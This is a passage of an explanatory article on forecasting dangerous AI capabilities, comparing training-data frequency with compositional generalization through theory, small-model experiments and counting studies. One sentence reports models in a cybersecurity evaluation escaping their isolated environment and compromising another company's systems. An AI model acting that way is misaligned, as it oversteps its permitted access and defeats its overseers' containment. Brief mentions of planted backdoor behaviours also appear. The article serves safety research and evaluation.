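# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities: training-data frequency or combination of common concepts

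## The question and the two ways of answering it

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating, before anyone has tested a model directly, whether it will be able to produce a particular kind of harmful output. The model may be a language model, which generates text and computer code, or an image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Both are trained on very large collections of examples, called training data. One way to forecast is to measure how often the harmful content appears in the training data. Another is to assess how well the model has learned the common concepts that make up that content, and whether it can combine them even if the training data never does. The two approaches can give opposite forecasts for the same model and the same content.

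Whether a capability is dangerous depends partly on the world around the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A good laboratory plan may matter a great deal to a group that has a laboratory but very little to anyone else. Training-data frequency and the combination of common concepts bear only on whether the model can produce the plan.

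A forecast also has to specify which output would count as success, from which model, with what help from the user and in how many attempts. The number of attempts is easy to overlook. A model that produces the output once in a thousand requests will probably look incapable in a test of fifty, yet a user who sends a thousand requests has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A model that usually refuses may still be capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists efficient ways of inferring such rare or suppressed capabilities among the open research problems.

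### Who needs a forecast

Developers are the first to need a forecast. Before training, they choose what to leave out of the data (data filtering), and before release, they choose who may use the model and with which safeguards. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The code lists reviews of training data among the inputs to a risk analysis, but its examples are poisoning and tampering, with no mention of the amount of harmful content.

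Outside evaluators work under tighter limits, often with restricted access to a model, little information about it and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A forecast at least helps them decide where to spend that time. Regulators have a different problem. Studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task provide some of the most direct evidence of danger, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that they can take months while models change from week to week. It proposes using data on older models to predict a new model's study result from its scores on public benchmarks.

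Others extrapolate from small or half-trained models to large ones. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this works for a model's average prediction error but not for individual abilities. Both the review and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) note that some abilities appear abruptly while the error falls smoothly. Unlike a trend line, frequency and combination offer a reason why a model should or should not have a particular ability.

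A direct test would settle many of these questions, but often nobody can run one. A developer choosing training data has no model to test yet. Some tests are also dangerous. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises.

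Other tests are illegal. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office wrote that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material and certain other illegal images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the Act lets ministers permit chosen organisations to possess abuse-image generators for testing. Researchers without this permission still have to reason from indirect evidence.

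### Training, concepts and counts

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Prompting means giving the finished model an instruction or other input, which steers its output without changing the weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers cannot recall open weights after release. A forecast for an open model therefore has to account for capabilities that other people may later add by fine-tuning.

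A concept is a nameable unit of content that someone can count in training data, such as an object, fact, style or skill. Concept frequency is the number of training samples that contain it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measure it for captioned pictures. They search the captions for the concept, run an automatic tagger over the images, and count the samples where both methods find it.

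Suppose an image generator has trained on 40,000 pictures with a teapot, 60,000 with a snowboard and 90,000 with a cactus, and a user asks for a picture of all three. No training picture contained all three, though some may have contained two. Co-occurrence frequency is the number of training samples in which all the concepts of a combination appear together, and here it is zero. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, define it for a request x and a data set D as

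f∩(x) = the number of samples d in D such that every concept in x appears in d.

They treat a combination as novel when f∩(x) is zero but the frequency of each part is above zero. Success on such a combination is compositional generalization.

Compositional reach is the set of outputs a model can produce by combining concepts it has learned, including combinations it never saw. It could be very large, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. The 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues compiled form about 10.9 billion different triples, while LAION-400M, one of the training sets they examined, holds roughly 400 million images. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) argue that a training set can hardly include every combination, so a reliable model has to handle some it has never seen. Many of the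 10.9 billion triples are nonsense, however, and the count doesn't guarantee that a model can produce the sensible ones.

### The two views as functions

The frequency view is the position that the best forecast of a model's ability to produce some content comes from how often that content appeared in training. Write S(x) for the success rate on a request and f(x) for the number of training samples that contain the whole of the requested content. A simple version is then

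S(x) = a + b · log₁₀(1 + f(x)),

where a is the success rate on content the model never saw and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in frequency. (The 1 keeps the logarithm defined at zero.) This is a log-linear trend: performance rises by a fixed amount each time frequency grows by a fixed factor. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, both invented for illustration, the model succeeds 40% of the time on content with 100 samples and 60% of the time on content with 1,000, and it reaches 100% at about 100,000. The picture of the teapot, snowboard and cactus has a frequency of zero, so the forecast is failure.

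Udandarao and colleagues state the log-linear relation for individual concepts. Applying it to a whole combination, as here, is the strongest version of the view, and someone sympathetic to their argument need not go that far. "Frequency" can also mean either a count or a share. The 40,000 teapots make up 4% of a million pictures but 0.04% of a hundred million. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in their experiments on filtering unsafe images.

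The composition view is the position that the best forecast comes from how well the model knows the parts and can combine them. In its simplest form,

S(x) = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ,

where s₁ to sₙ are the model's success rates on each part alone and n is the number of parts. Wiedemer and colleagues motivate the product with a simple search engine that first finds every picture with one object and then keeps those that also contain the other. It has to get both stages right, so the probabilities multiply. If the image generator draws each of its three objects correctly 95% of the time, the forecast for the full picture is about 86%. Co-occurrence frequency appears nowhere in the formula.

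The product assumes that the parts fail independently and that combining them adds no further chance of failure. The second assumption seems harmless for a cactus next to a teapot, but it is much less safe for a red teapot on a green snowboard, since a model can handle both colours well and still attach them to the wrong objects. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that these more complex combinations may be harder to predict. A forecaster who takes the composition view therefore needs some evidence of how reliably the model combines parts, as well as a list of the parts it has learned well.

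### Three kinds of harmful output

A model can assemble more of some harmful outputs than others from common concepts, so either view could be right about one kind of output and wrong about another.

A model must learn a recalled fact, such as the height of a particular lighthouse, as a whole. It cannot work out the number from knowing what lighthouses are and how people write heights. The frequency view is most plausible for such facts, because there are no parts from which to build the answer. The exception is when the user supplies the fact in the prompt. Evaluators therefore distinguish closed-book tests, which a model answers from its own knowledge, from open-book tests, in which the prompt supplies the needed information and the model has to use it rather than recall it.

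Combining familiar content can be harmful even when each part is common and harmless on its own. The teapot picture also combines familiar parts, though the result is harmless, and it is where the two views disagree most clearly.

The remaining kind is a task of many steps, such as a long piece of programming. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) writes out the formula: if each step fails independently with probability e, success over T steps is

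(1 − e)ᵀ.

This is the same product as in the composition view, with equal factors and a large n. If each step fails 1% of the time, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. On a twenty-step task, raising per-step success from 90% to 99% raises overall success from 12% to 82%, which may be one reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly. So the composition view is not always the more alarming of the two. On long tasks, its formula gives a low chance of success unless the model is nearly perfect at every step, and a single step that depends on an unknown fact can bring the product close to zero.

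A constant failure rate is only a first approximation. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that agents probably fail less often per minute as a task goes on. The paper objects that success rates across a set of tasks cannot distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easier and harder tasks.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes a coarser distinction in its discussion of data filtering. It separates complex harmful behaviours, such as assistance with weapon development, from simpler ones, such as offensive text.

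### Where the views overlap

How well a model knows a part may depend on how often that part appeared in the training data. With the same invented constants, the frequency formula gives success rates of about 92%, 96% and 99% for the three objects separately. Multiplying these rates gives a composition forecast of 87%, computed entirely from counts. If the cactus is replaced with an object that appears in only 100 pictures, the forecast drops to about 35%. Wiedemer and colleagues build a predictor on the same idea, using the geometric mean of the parts' frequencies, which is 60,000 for the teapot, snowboard and cactus. Like the product of the success rates, the geometric mean drops sharply when one object is rare.

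The two views therefore disagree about whether the frequency of the whole combination matters or the frequency of its parts. Relevant evidence is harder to find than it seems, because a combination can never appear more often than its rarest part. If the whole is common, so are all its parts, and both views forecast success as long as the parts are few. If the parts are rare, the whole is rare too, and both forecast failure. The forecasts differ only when the parts are common and the whole is rare or absent.

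Data filtering tends to leave a model in that position, because it removes the samples that someone has labelled harmful but keeps most of the ordinary material from which a model might reassemble them. A clean data set would give some reassurance to an evaluator who trusts the frequency view, but one who trusts the composition view would still want to test whether the model knows the component concepts and can combine them, using harmless content as a proxy for the harmful kind.

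## Theory, and small models trained to test it

Each view has a mathematical theory behind it, and researchers have tested both theories on small models. Small models give researchers control that is impossible with trillions of words from the web. A researcher can write the whole training set, decide how often each concept appears in it, and retrain the model with one number changed.

### Learning skills in order of use

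On the frequency side, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why some abilities appear abruptly while a language model's loss (its average prediction error) falls smoothly. The loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size or training data shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same factor.

They answer that a model's knowledge comes in separate chunks, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, so a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness, starting with those it needs most often.

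The theory also assumes that this need follows a power law. With the quanta ranked from most to least used, the probability that a randomly chosen training sample needs quantum number k is

p(k) ∝ 1 / k¹⁺ᵅ,

where α is a positive constant and ∝ means "is proportional to". A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on every sample that needs a later one. Adding up the probabilities of all the later quanta gives the loss that remains:

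L(n) − L(∞) ∝ 1 / nᵅ.

Here L(∞) is the loss of a model that has learned every quantum. Each new quantum suddenly improves the loss on a few samples, and thousands of these small drops together look like a smooth curve.

Training-data frequency enters through a threshold. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns a quantum once it has seen some fixed number τ of samples that use it. In a training set of D samples, about D · p(k) samples use quantum k. The model therefore learns every quantum down to the rank where D · p(k) drops to τ, which gives

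n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)).

With α = 0.4, the value in the main experiment, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many quanta, and its remaining loss roughly halves.

For that experiment, the researchers invented a problem with 500 subtasks and made some far more common than others. Each input is a string of ones and zeros. One part of the string identifies the subtask, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones at three positions specific to that subtask is odd or even. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

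Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and found that the loss on most words improved at several sizes rather than at one. This could mean that most predictions draw on several quanta, or that learning doesn't come in chunks at all. They say that learning in chunks is probably their riskiest assumption. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions into clusters that each seemed to rely on one skill. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so the result would be compatible with other theories too. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that even on the invented problem, the loss tends to fall faster during training than the quantization model predicts,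 though more slowly than a rival "Domino" model predicts.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help predict the training data. This means counting uses of a skill rather than texts on a topic. Converting units, for example, helps a model predict recipes, physics homework and travel guides, so a search for texts on one hazardous topic would miss nearly all the samples that taught the model to convert units. The theory supports forecasting from frequency, but gives little support to counting only the harmful texts.

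It also predicts that a single quantum will jump from absent to present at the threshold, whereas under a log-linear trend performance climbs steadily with frequency. The two patterns are compatible only if the task needs several quanta with very different frequencies, which spreads out the jumps.

### Thresholds in language models

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds using invented biographies. They made up 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about someone's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

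A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. It began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights had four times as many biographies to learn. Its accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and jumped to 80% at a share of 40%. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps on a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

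Longer training did not make up for a low share. When the researchers held the share at 20% and trained the smaller model sixteen times as long, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, it still recalled almost none of them. A forecast of its knowledge based only on that count would have been badly wrong.

Their explanation is that a small model has limited room, and training fills that room with whatever lowers the average loss most. Web text makes up most of the data, so learning slightly more about web text pays better than learning a biography. This changes once the biographies are common enough, or the model is large enough that it has already taken the easy gains from the web text. From this reasoning they derive the share of the training data that a single fact must reach before a model of size M learns it:

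f(threshold) ∝ 1 / M¹⁺ᵅ,

where α now describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a roughly similar relation in three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for frequency.

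This is a problem for forecasting a large model's abilities by training a small one. If the small model has not learned a fact at all, that may only mean the fact is below the small model's threshold, and Gu and colleagues warn that such tests can give "little to no predictive signal".

The total amount of text on a topic can also be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies made up the same share of the training data. The model then recalled about 37% of the original set, up from almost nothing. A topic with few facts, each repeated often, is easier to learn than a topic with many facts, each repeated rarely, even if both take up the same amount of text. Changes will probably be less abrupt with real data, because sources such as Wikipedia mix simple facts with difficult ideas, which have different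 thresholds. The researchers still expect thresholds to hold for individual facts.

When someone deliberately plants a behaviour in a model, the number of training samples seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a few hundred samples worked as well on a model with 13 billion weights as on one with 600 million. The two findings may be compatible, because a planted behaviour can be a single rule that takes up very little room in the model, whereas hundreds of thousands of biographies compete for space with each other and with the rest of the data. If so, the count is the better guide for an isolated rule and the share for a large body of facts, though nobody has tested this directly. The same choice between count and share arises for unsafe images.

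### Why lower loss could bring new combinations

Thresholds for single facts and skills do not show what happens when a task needs several at once. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills out of 1,000. A training set of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), cut into passages of 1,000 tokens, contains 10 billion passages. Even if every passage used a different set of five skills, the passages would cover about one combination in 800.

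*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a reason to expect models to handle many combinations they have never seen. The argument starts from a model's loss, part of which is unavoidable because a writer can continue a sentence in many ways and no model can know which one comes next. The rest comes from the model's mistakes, including misunderstandings. Arora and Goyal use the old example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that cannot tell who feared violence will often predict the surrounding text badly. They assume that multiple-choice questions about each passage would catch such misunderstandings, so that a model's errors on the questions closely track the avoidable part of its loss.

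Arora and Goyal then assume that each passage draws on several skills, picked at random from a large set. Most of their argument depends on this assumption. Under it, a model that fails on only a few passages cannot have a high failure rate on a large fraction of the skills. They prove this with random graph theory, and the proof holds regardless of which passages the model fails on.

Arora and Goyal argue that scaling up a model extends its competence from single skills to combinations of skills. If a model misunderstands 10% of passages and the passages are joined at random in pairs, it misunderstands some part of at most 20% of the pairs. Under the scaling laws they use, making the model and its training data ten times larger cuts the avoidable loss roughly in half. The larger model then misunderstands about 5% of single passages, and so some part of at most 10% of the pairs. It now does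 as well on pairs of skills as the smaller model did on single skills. Another tenfold increase brings it to the same level on sets of four, and one more on sets of eight. In their example, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is proficient in most sets of eight drawn from 10,000 skills. They count about 10³² such sets, so the model cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

A glued pair is a rather generous test of combination, since the first half may need only one skill and the second half only the other. Using both skills in the same sentence seems harder. The guarantee also covers only text like the training text, and only most combinations. A forecaster tends to worry about one particular combination, perhaps one that people have little reason to write in ordinary text, and the theorem doesn't rule out failure on that combination. Still, it implies that a combination's absence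 from the training data is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. Researchers later checked this prediction on real chatbots with a test called Skill-Mix.

Frequency still matters in the theory, because models become competent at frequent skills sooner than at rare ones, and at combinations of frequent skills sooner than at combinations that include rare ones. But the theory does not require the combination itself to be frequent.

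### When every part has to be in place

Arora and Goyal work out what happens as models grow, while Okawa and colleagues offer a simpler model of what happens during a single training run.

Suppose a task needs n abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning any given ability that it still lacks. The chance of failing to learn that ability at every one of t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance of having learned it by step t is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. If the model learns the abilities independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all n of them is

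P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

This is the product from the composition view again, with time added. For p = 0.01 it gives:

| Training steps | One ability | A task that needs five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

Someone who tests the five-part task at step 50 sees almost no success. If they assume steady progress of one percentage point every 50 steps, they will expect 6% at step 300, but the actual figure is 78%. The single ability was already at 40% at step 50, and a tester who had measured it and knew that the task had five such parts could have worked out the rest of the curve. Early failure on a task with many parts is therefore poor evidence of later failure. It is much stronger evidence if the model is also failing at the individual parts.

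The training time a model needs also grows slowly with the number of parts. With the same p, a model has an even chance of having one ability after 69 steps, all of five abilities after about 200, and all of fifty after about 430. Okawa and colleagues point out that continued training would produce an explosion of capabilities, because many combinations become achievable at almost the same time.

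If just one of the five abilities has p = 0.001 instead of 0.01, perhaps because few training samples contain it, the chance of having all five at step 300 falls from 78% to 21%.

### Shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa and colleagues tested these ideas on diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. They trained the models on 5,000 pictures, each showing a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. Instead of a caption, each picture came with three digits that specified its shape, color and size exactly. This removed a common source of failure, since a generator that works from captions may draw the wrong thing because it misinterpreted the words.

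Okawa and colleagues trained models on four of the eight possible combinations of three attributes with two values each, then asked the models for the other four. They measured each combination's distance from the training data by counting the attributes in which it differed from the nearest training combination. The small blue triangle was the furthest, with two differences.

The distance determined the order in which the models learned the combinations. They first learned to draw the ones they had seen, then those with one difference, at around the 20th pass through the data, and finally the small blue triangle, at around the 40th. This last ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the model had been getting shapes and sizes roughly right since about the fourth pass. Most of the training pictures were red, and the model kept drawing red objects when it should have drawn blue ones, which delayed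 the whole combination. A score that averages the three attributes would have shown steady progress, whereas a score that multiplies them stayed low and then rose sharply.

The researchers also varied the number of samples of particular combinations from 0 to 300. About ten samples were enough for a model to learn quickly how to change an object's colour. The threshold for changing its shape was higher. Models needed more samples to draw unseen combinations than to draw the ones in the training set, so a model can reproduce a concept in familiar settings before it can use it in new ones.

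Models sometimes failed to combine concepts even with enough samples of each one. One training set included every attribute value but in badly chosen combinations, and the model learned to associate small size with triangles, so it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on an added combination did not fix this, and adding some of the missing combinations made the model forget things it had already learned. Composition requires training data in which the parts vary separately.

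Okawa and colleagues suggest that, because of these thresholds, developers may not need a perfect filter for harmful pictures. A filter will almost certainly miss a few pictures in a large data set, but if fewer than the critical number remain, the model may never learn the concept they show.

The evidence for this is thin, though it would be good news if true. Ten samples is a very low bar, and a developer couldn't use the experiment to predict whether a concept will behave like colour or like shape. In Gu and colleagues' results, the threshold also falls as models grow, so a filter that keeps a fact below one model's threshold may leave it well above the threshold of a model ten times larger. The suggestion also doesn't help when every part of the harmful content is common.

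Okawa and colleagues repeated part of the work on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three attributes. The models again learned the combinations mostly in order of distance. The researchers attribute the one exception to an imbalance between women and men in the data. The models did not reach full accuracy on every combination in the time available.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

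Several of the same researchers then asked whether a model that fails to draw a new combination really lacks the ability. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on drawing small blue circles.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached almost perfect accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on copies of the models saved during training. One method exaggerated the colour values in the prompt, and the other added or subtracted the part of the model's internal signal that stands for a concept such as blue. Both methods produced small blue circles consistently, but only from about 6,000 steps onwards. The model had learned to combine size and colour by then,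 but in some runs it never learned to do so in response to an ordinary prompt.

The gap was wider on photographs. One model was trained on celebrity faces that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts never got it to generate a woman in a hat during 2 million training steps, while the internal method began to work after roughly 500,000 steps.

Incomplete captions caused a similar problem. When Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in half of the captions for red triangles, ordinary prompts for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerated prompts succeeded after about 1,000. Web captions leave out a lot, so this problem could be common in real image generators, but the experiment used only simple shapes.

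The frequency view predicts that models fail on unseen combinations, but these experiments suggest that some of those failures occur because the prompt doesn't draw out an ability the model has. Evaluators therefore have reason to prompt a model in more than one way. The experiments matter most for models with open weights, because users can also change the model's internals as Park and colleagues did.

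In the same study, with the number of pictures held fixed, the models learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more strongly, and size faster when the difference between large and small was greater. This complicates forecasts based on counts, because two equally frequent concepts can take very different amounts of training, depending on how much each one changes the picture.

### Scale helps if the training data covers the parts

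The web is far more varied than four combinations of coloured shapes. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied much larger families of artificial tasks. Each family has a set of modules, and each task combines several of them. For example, choosing six of 32 modules gives about 900,000 combinations. They trained plain neural networks, with no special design for composition, on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. In some experiments they withheld more than 99% of the tasks from training.

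The networks got better at unseen tasks when the researchers added training tasks, and also when they made the networks larger. Larger networks could have done worse, because they have more room to memorise the training tasks one by one instead of learning the common structure. As the task families grew, the networks needed more training tasks, but that number rose more slowly than the total number of tasks.

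Redhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that a network can represent such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more, so as families grow, the general solution needs far fewer neurons than the memorised one. The proof shows that this solution exists, but not that training will produce it.

The results depended heavily on which tasks the training set contained. Networks failed when a module never appeared in training, or when one group of modules appeared only with each other. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few rare ones noticeably reduced performance. These results match the failures Okawa and colleagues found with badly chosen combinations. They suggest that, on the composition view, data filtering would work only if it removed one of the component concepts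 almost completely or separated it from everything else.

Redhardt and colleagues found some support in real image generators. They asked four of them for pictures such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, and checked how well they could read the separate concepts from each generator's internal activity. The generators succeeded more often on kinds of picture whose concepts were easy to read. The correlation was clear but left much unexplained, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows how to tell which real-world training sets support composition.

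Step-by-step reasoning may further extend a model's ability to combine concepts. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) theoretically analyzes the odd-or-even problem, which has 161,700 possible tasks when three of 100 positions are relevant. Under the proof's assumptions, a model that can write out intermediate steps needs to train on only about 1,000 of these tasks, because each step is a small choice that recurs across many of them. This reduction does not apply to a model that has to answer in one go.

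### Parts that depend on each other

Okawa and colleagues multiply probabilities because they assume that a model learns each part independently. Real skills may not behave like that, in which case multiplying could greatly underestimate or overestimate the chance that a model has all the parts. With the earlier numbers, five parts and p = 0.01, multiplying gives a 1% chance at step 50. If all five parts depend on one underlying skill and arrive together, the chance is 40%. At step 300, multiplying gives 78%, but if the model can start on each part only after it has learned the one before, the chance is about 18%.

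The quantization model makes a similar assumption. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), two of whom worked on the original model, describe this as one of its main limitations in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They built a version of the odd-or-even problem in which one task depends on others. Four small tasks each involve four positions, and a composite task involves all sixteen. They trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion samples. They trained another 40 on an equal mix of the composite and the four small tasks, and 27 learned the composite, typically within 200 million samples.

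Only a fifth of those 200 million samples showed the composite task. The networks that failed had therefore seen the whole task about fifty times as often as the typical network that succeeded. For this task, the presence of the parts predicted whether a network would learn the whole far better than the frequency of the whole did. However, the authors call the task "fairly contrived" and note that many specialised systems do well after training only on data from their own field. The training data also included the composite task, so the experiment shows that training on the parts helps a network learn the whole, which is a weaker result than compositional generalization.

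Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, have since revised the quantization model to allow for such dependence. In their version, a model's next skill is the one with the highest value of

demand / conditional complexity.

Demand is the share of training samples that need the skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the model already knows. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is difficult to learn from scratch but fairly easy for a network that can already square, since it only has to square three times.

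When all tasks were equally complex, networks learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. In a later experiment, some tasks built on others, and only the frequency of the advanced tasks relative to the simple ones varied. At nearly equal frequencies, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, the networks mostly learned those first, apparently without using the simple ones. Frequency can thus determine whether a network learns an advanced task by combining simpler ones. A network that has learned a common combination as a single block may not have the separate parts to use elsewhere.

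A forecaster can estimate demand by counting, but estimating conditional complexity, or how hard a skill is for a particular model, requires knowing what the model has already learned and how the skills connect. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the parts of each task because they had invented them. Nobody has a comparable list for a real hazardous task, and one expert might divide it into five parts while another divides it into fifty.

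Numbers from small models carry over to large ones even less well than mechanisms do. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which help researchers form hypotheses about the human brain but cannot settle medical questions. The ten samples of a coloured circle in their experiment are not an estimate of how many pictures a commercial image generator would need to learn a harmful concept.

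## Counting studies: performance against frequency in the training data

Training a large language model many times with different amounts of text on each topic would be too expensive, so researchers who study models trained on web data work with a finished model. They choose test items, such as trivia questions or species of bird, and count the training samples that match each one. They then group the items by count, usually in bins that each span a tenfold range, and plot the model's average score in each bin against the logarithm of the count. If the points form a rising straight line, performance follows a log-linear trend.

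The method needs access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models whose developers published their data, and these models have generally been weaker than the best commercial models of their time.

### Facts and the documents that contain them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2023) studied how a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of training documents relevant to each question. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. Searching for the words alone would confuse people and places that share a name, so the researchers used an entity linker, a program that matches each mention to an entry in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine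 with 128 processor cores.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, or b = 0.1 in the formula for the frequency view. At that rate, doubling the number of documents about a fact adds only about three points.

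Across all the study's questions, the number of documents that mention one of the two entities, such as Dante or Florence, also predicts accuracy. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither entity's count correlated with accuracy. The single-entity counts seem to predict accuracy only because common entities also tend to appear together more often. For recalled facts, then, having many training documents about each entity does not make up for having few that mention both, which is what the frequency view predicts.

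Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring human accuracy. Annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this tested reading rather than memory. Models given the right paragraph in the prompt are a fairer comparison, and they also did better on rare questions than on common ones, reversing their usual trend. Paragraphs from an ordinary search program raised the models' accuracy at every frequency, most of all on rare questions. Low frequency is therefore much weaker protection when a user can look up the missing fact and paste it into the prompt.

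The strongest evidence that frequency causes the trend is a retraining experiment. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They picked 100 questions from each frequency bin, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, which the first model could rarely answer anyway.

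Deleting the documents that supported a few hundred questions removed about 30% of the corpus, including everything else those documents contained. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, so not all of the drop in performance comes from the missing facts.

### Pictures and their captions

Udandarao and colleagues measured the same relationship for pictures. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and examined 34 models, trained on five collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned pictures. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, and the other 24 generated images. Across tasks, model designs and training sets, performance tended to rise linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

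The researchers then tested two other explanations for the trend. The first was that common concepts score well only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, they took a set of 200 million samples, removed the 50 million that most resembled the test pictures, and examined a model trained on the rest. It did much worse overall, but its scores still rose with frequency. The second was that the trend is a quirk of the web, but it also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

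The evidence is weaker for image generators, which matter most for harmful pictures. The main result for them uses an automatic score of how attractive a picture is, which can be high even when the picture shows the wrong thing. Automatic scores of how well pictures matched their prompts showed a similar trend, but existing human ratings were inconsistent, so the researchers ran a small study. Six people judged whether Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had produced accurate portraits of 360 public figures. Their accuracy ratings rose with the logarithm of frequency.

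Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the "zero-shot" ability of these models is largely misnamed. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has had no training on that task. If the concepts in the test appeared thousands of times in pretraining, a good score is little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar concept. This criticism of the label is fair, but it doesn't show that models cannot combine familiar concepts into something new. The researchers leave combinations as an open problem.

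Better models also lose less accuracy on rare concepts. The researchers built a test of 290 of them, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. One of OpenAI's early CLIP models scored 34% on it, against 63% on ImageNet, a standard test of objects and animals. A larger model trained on more carefully selected data scored 72% on the rare concepts and 83% on ImageNet, which narrowed the gap from about 30 points to under 12.

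### How many pictures a model needs to imitate someone

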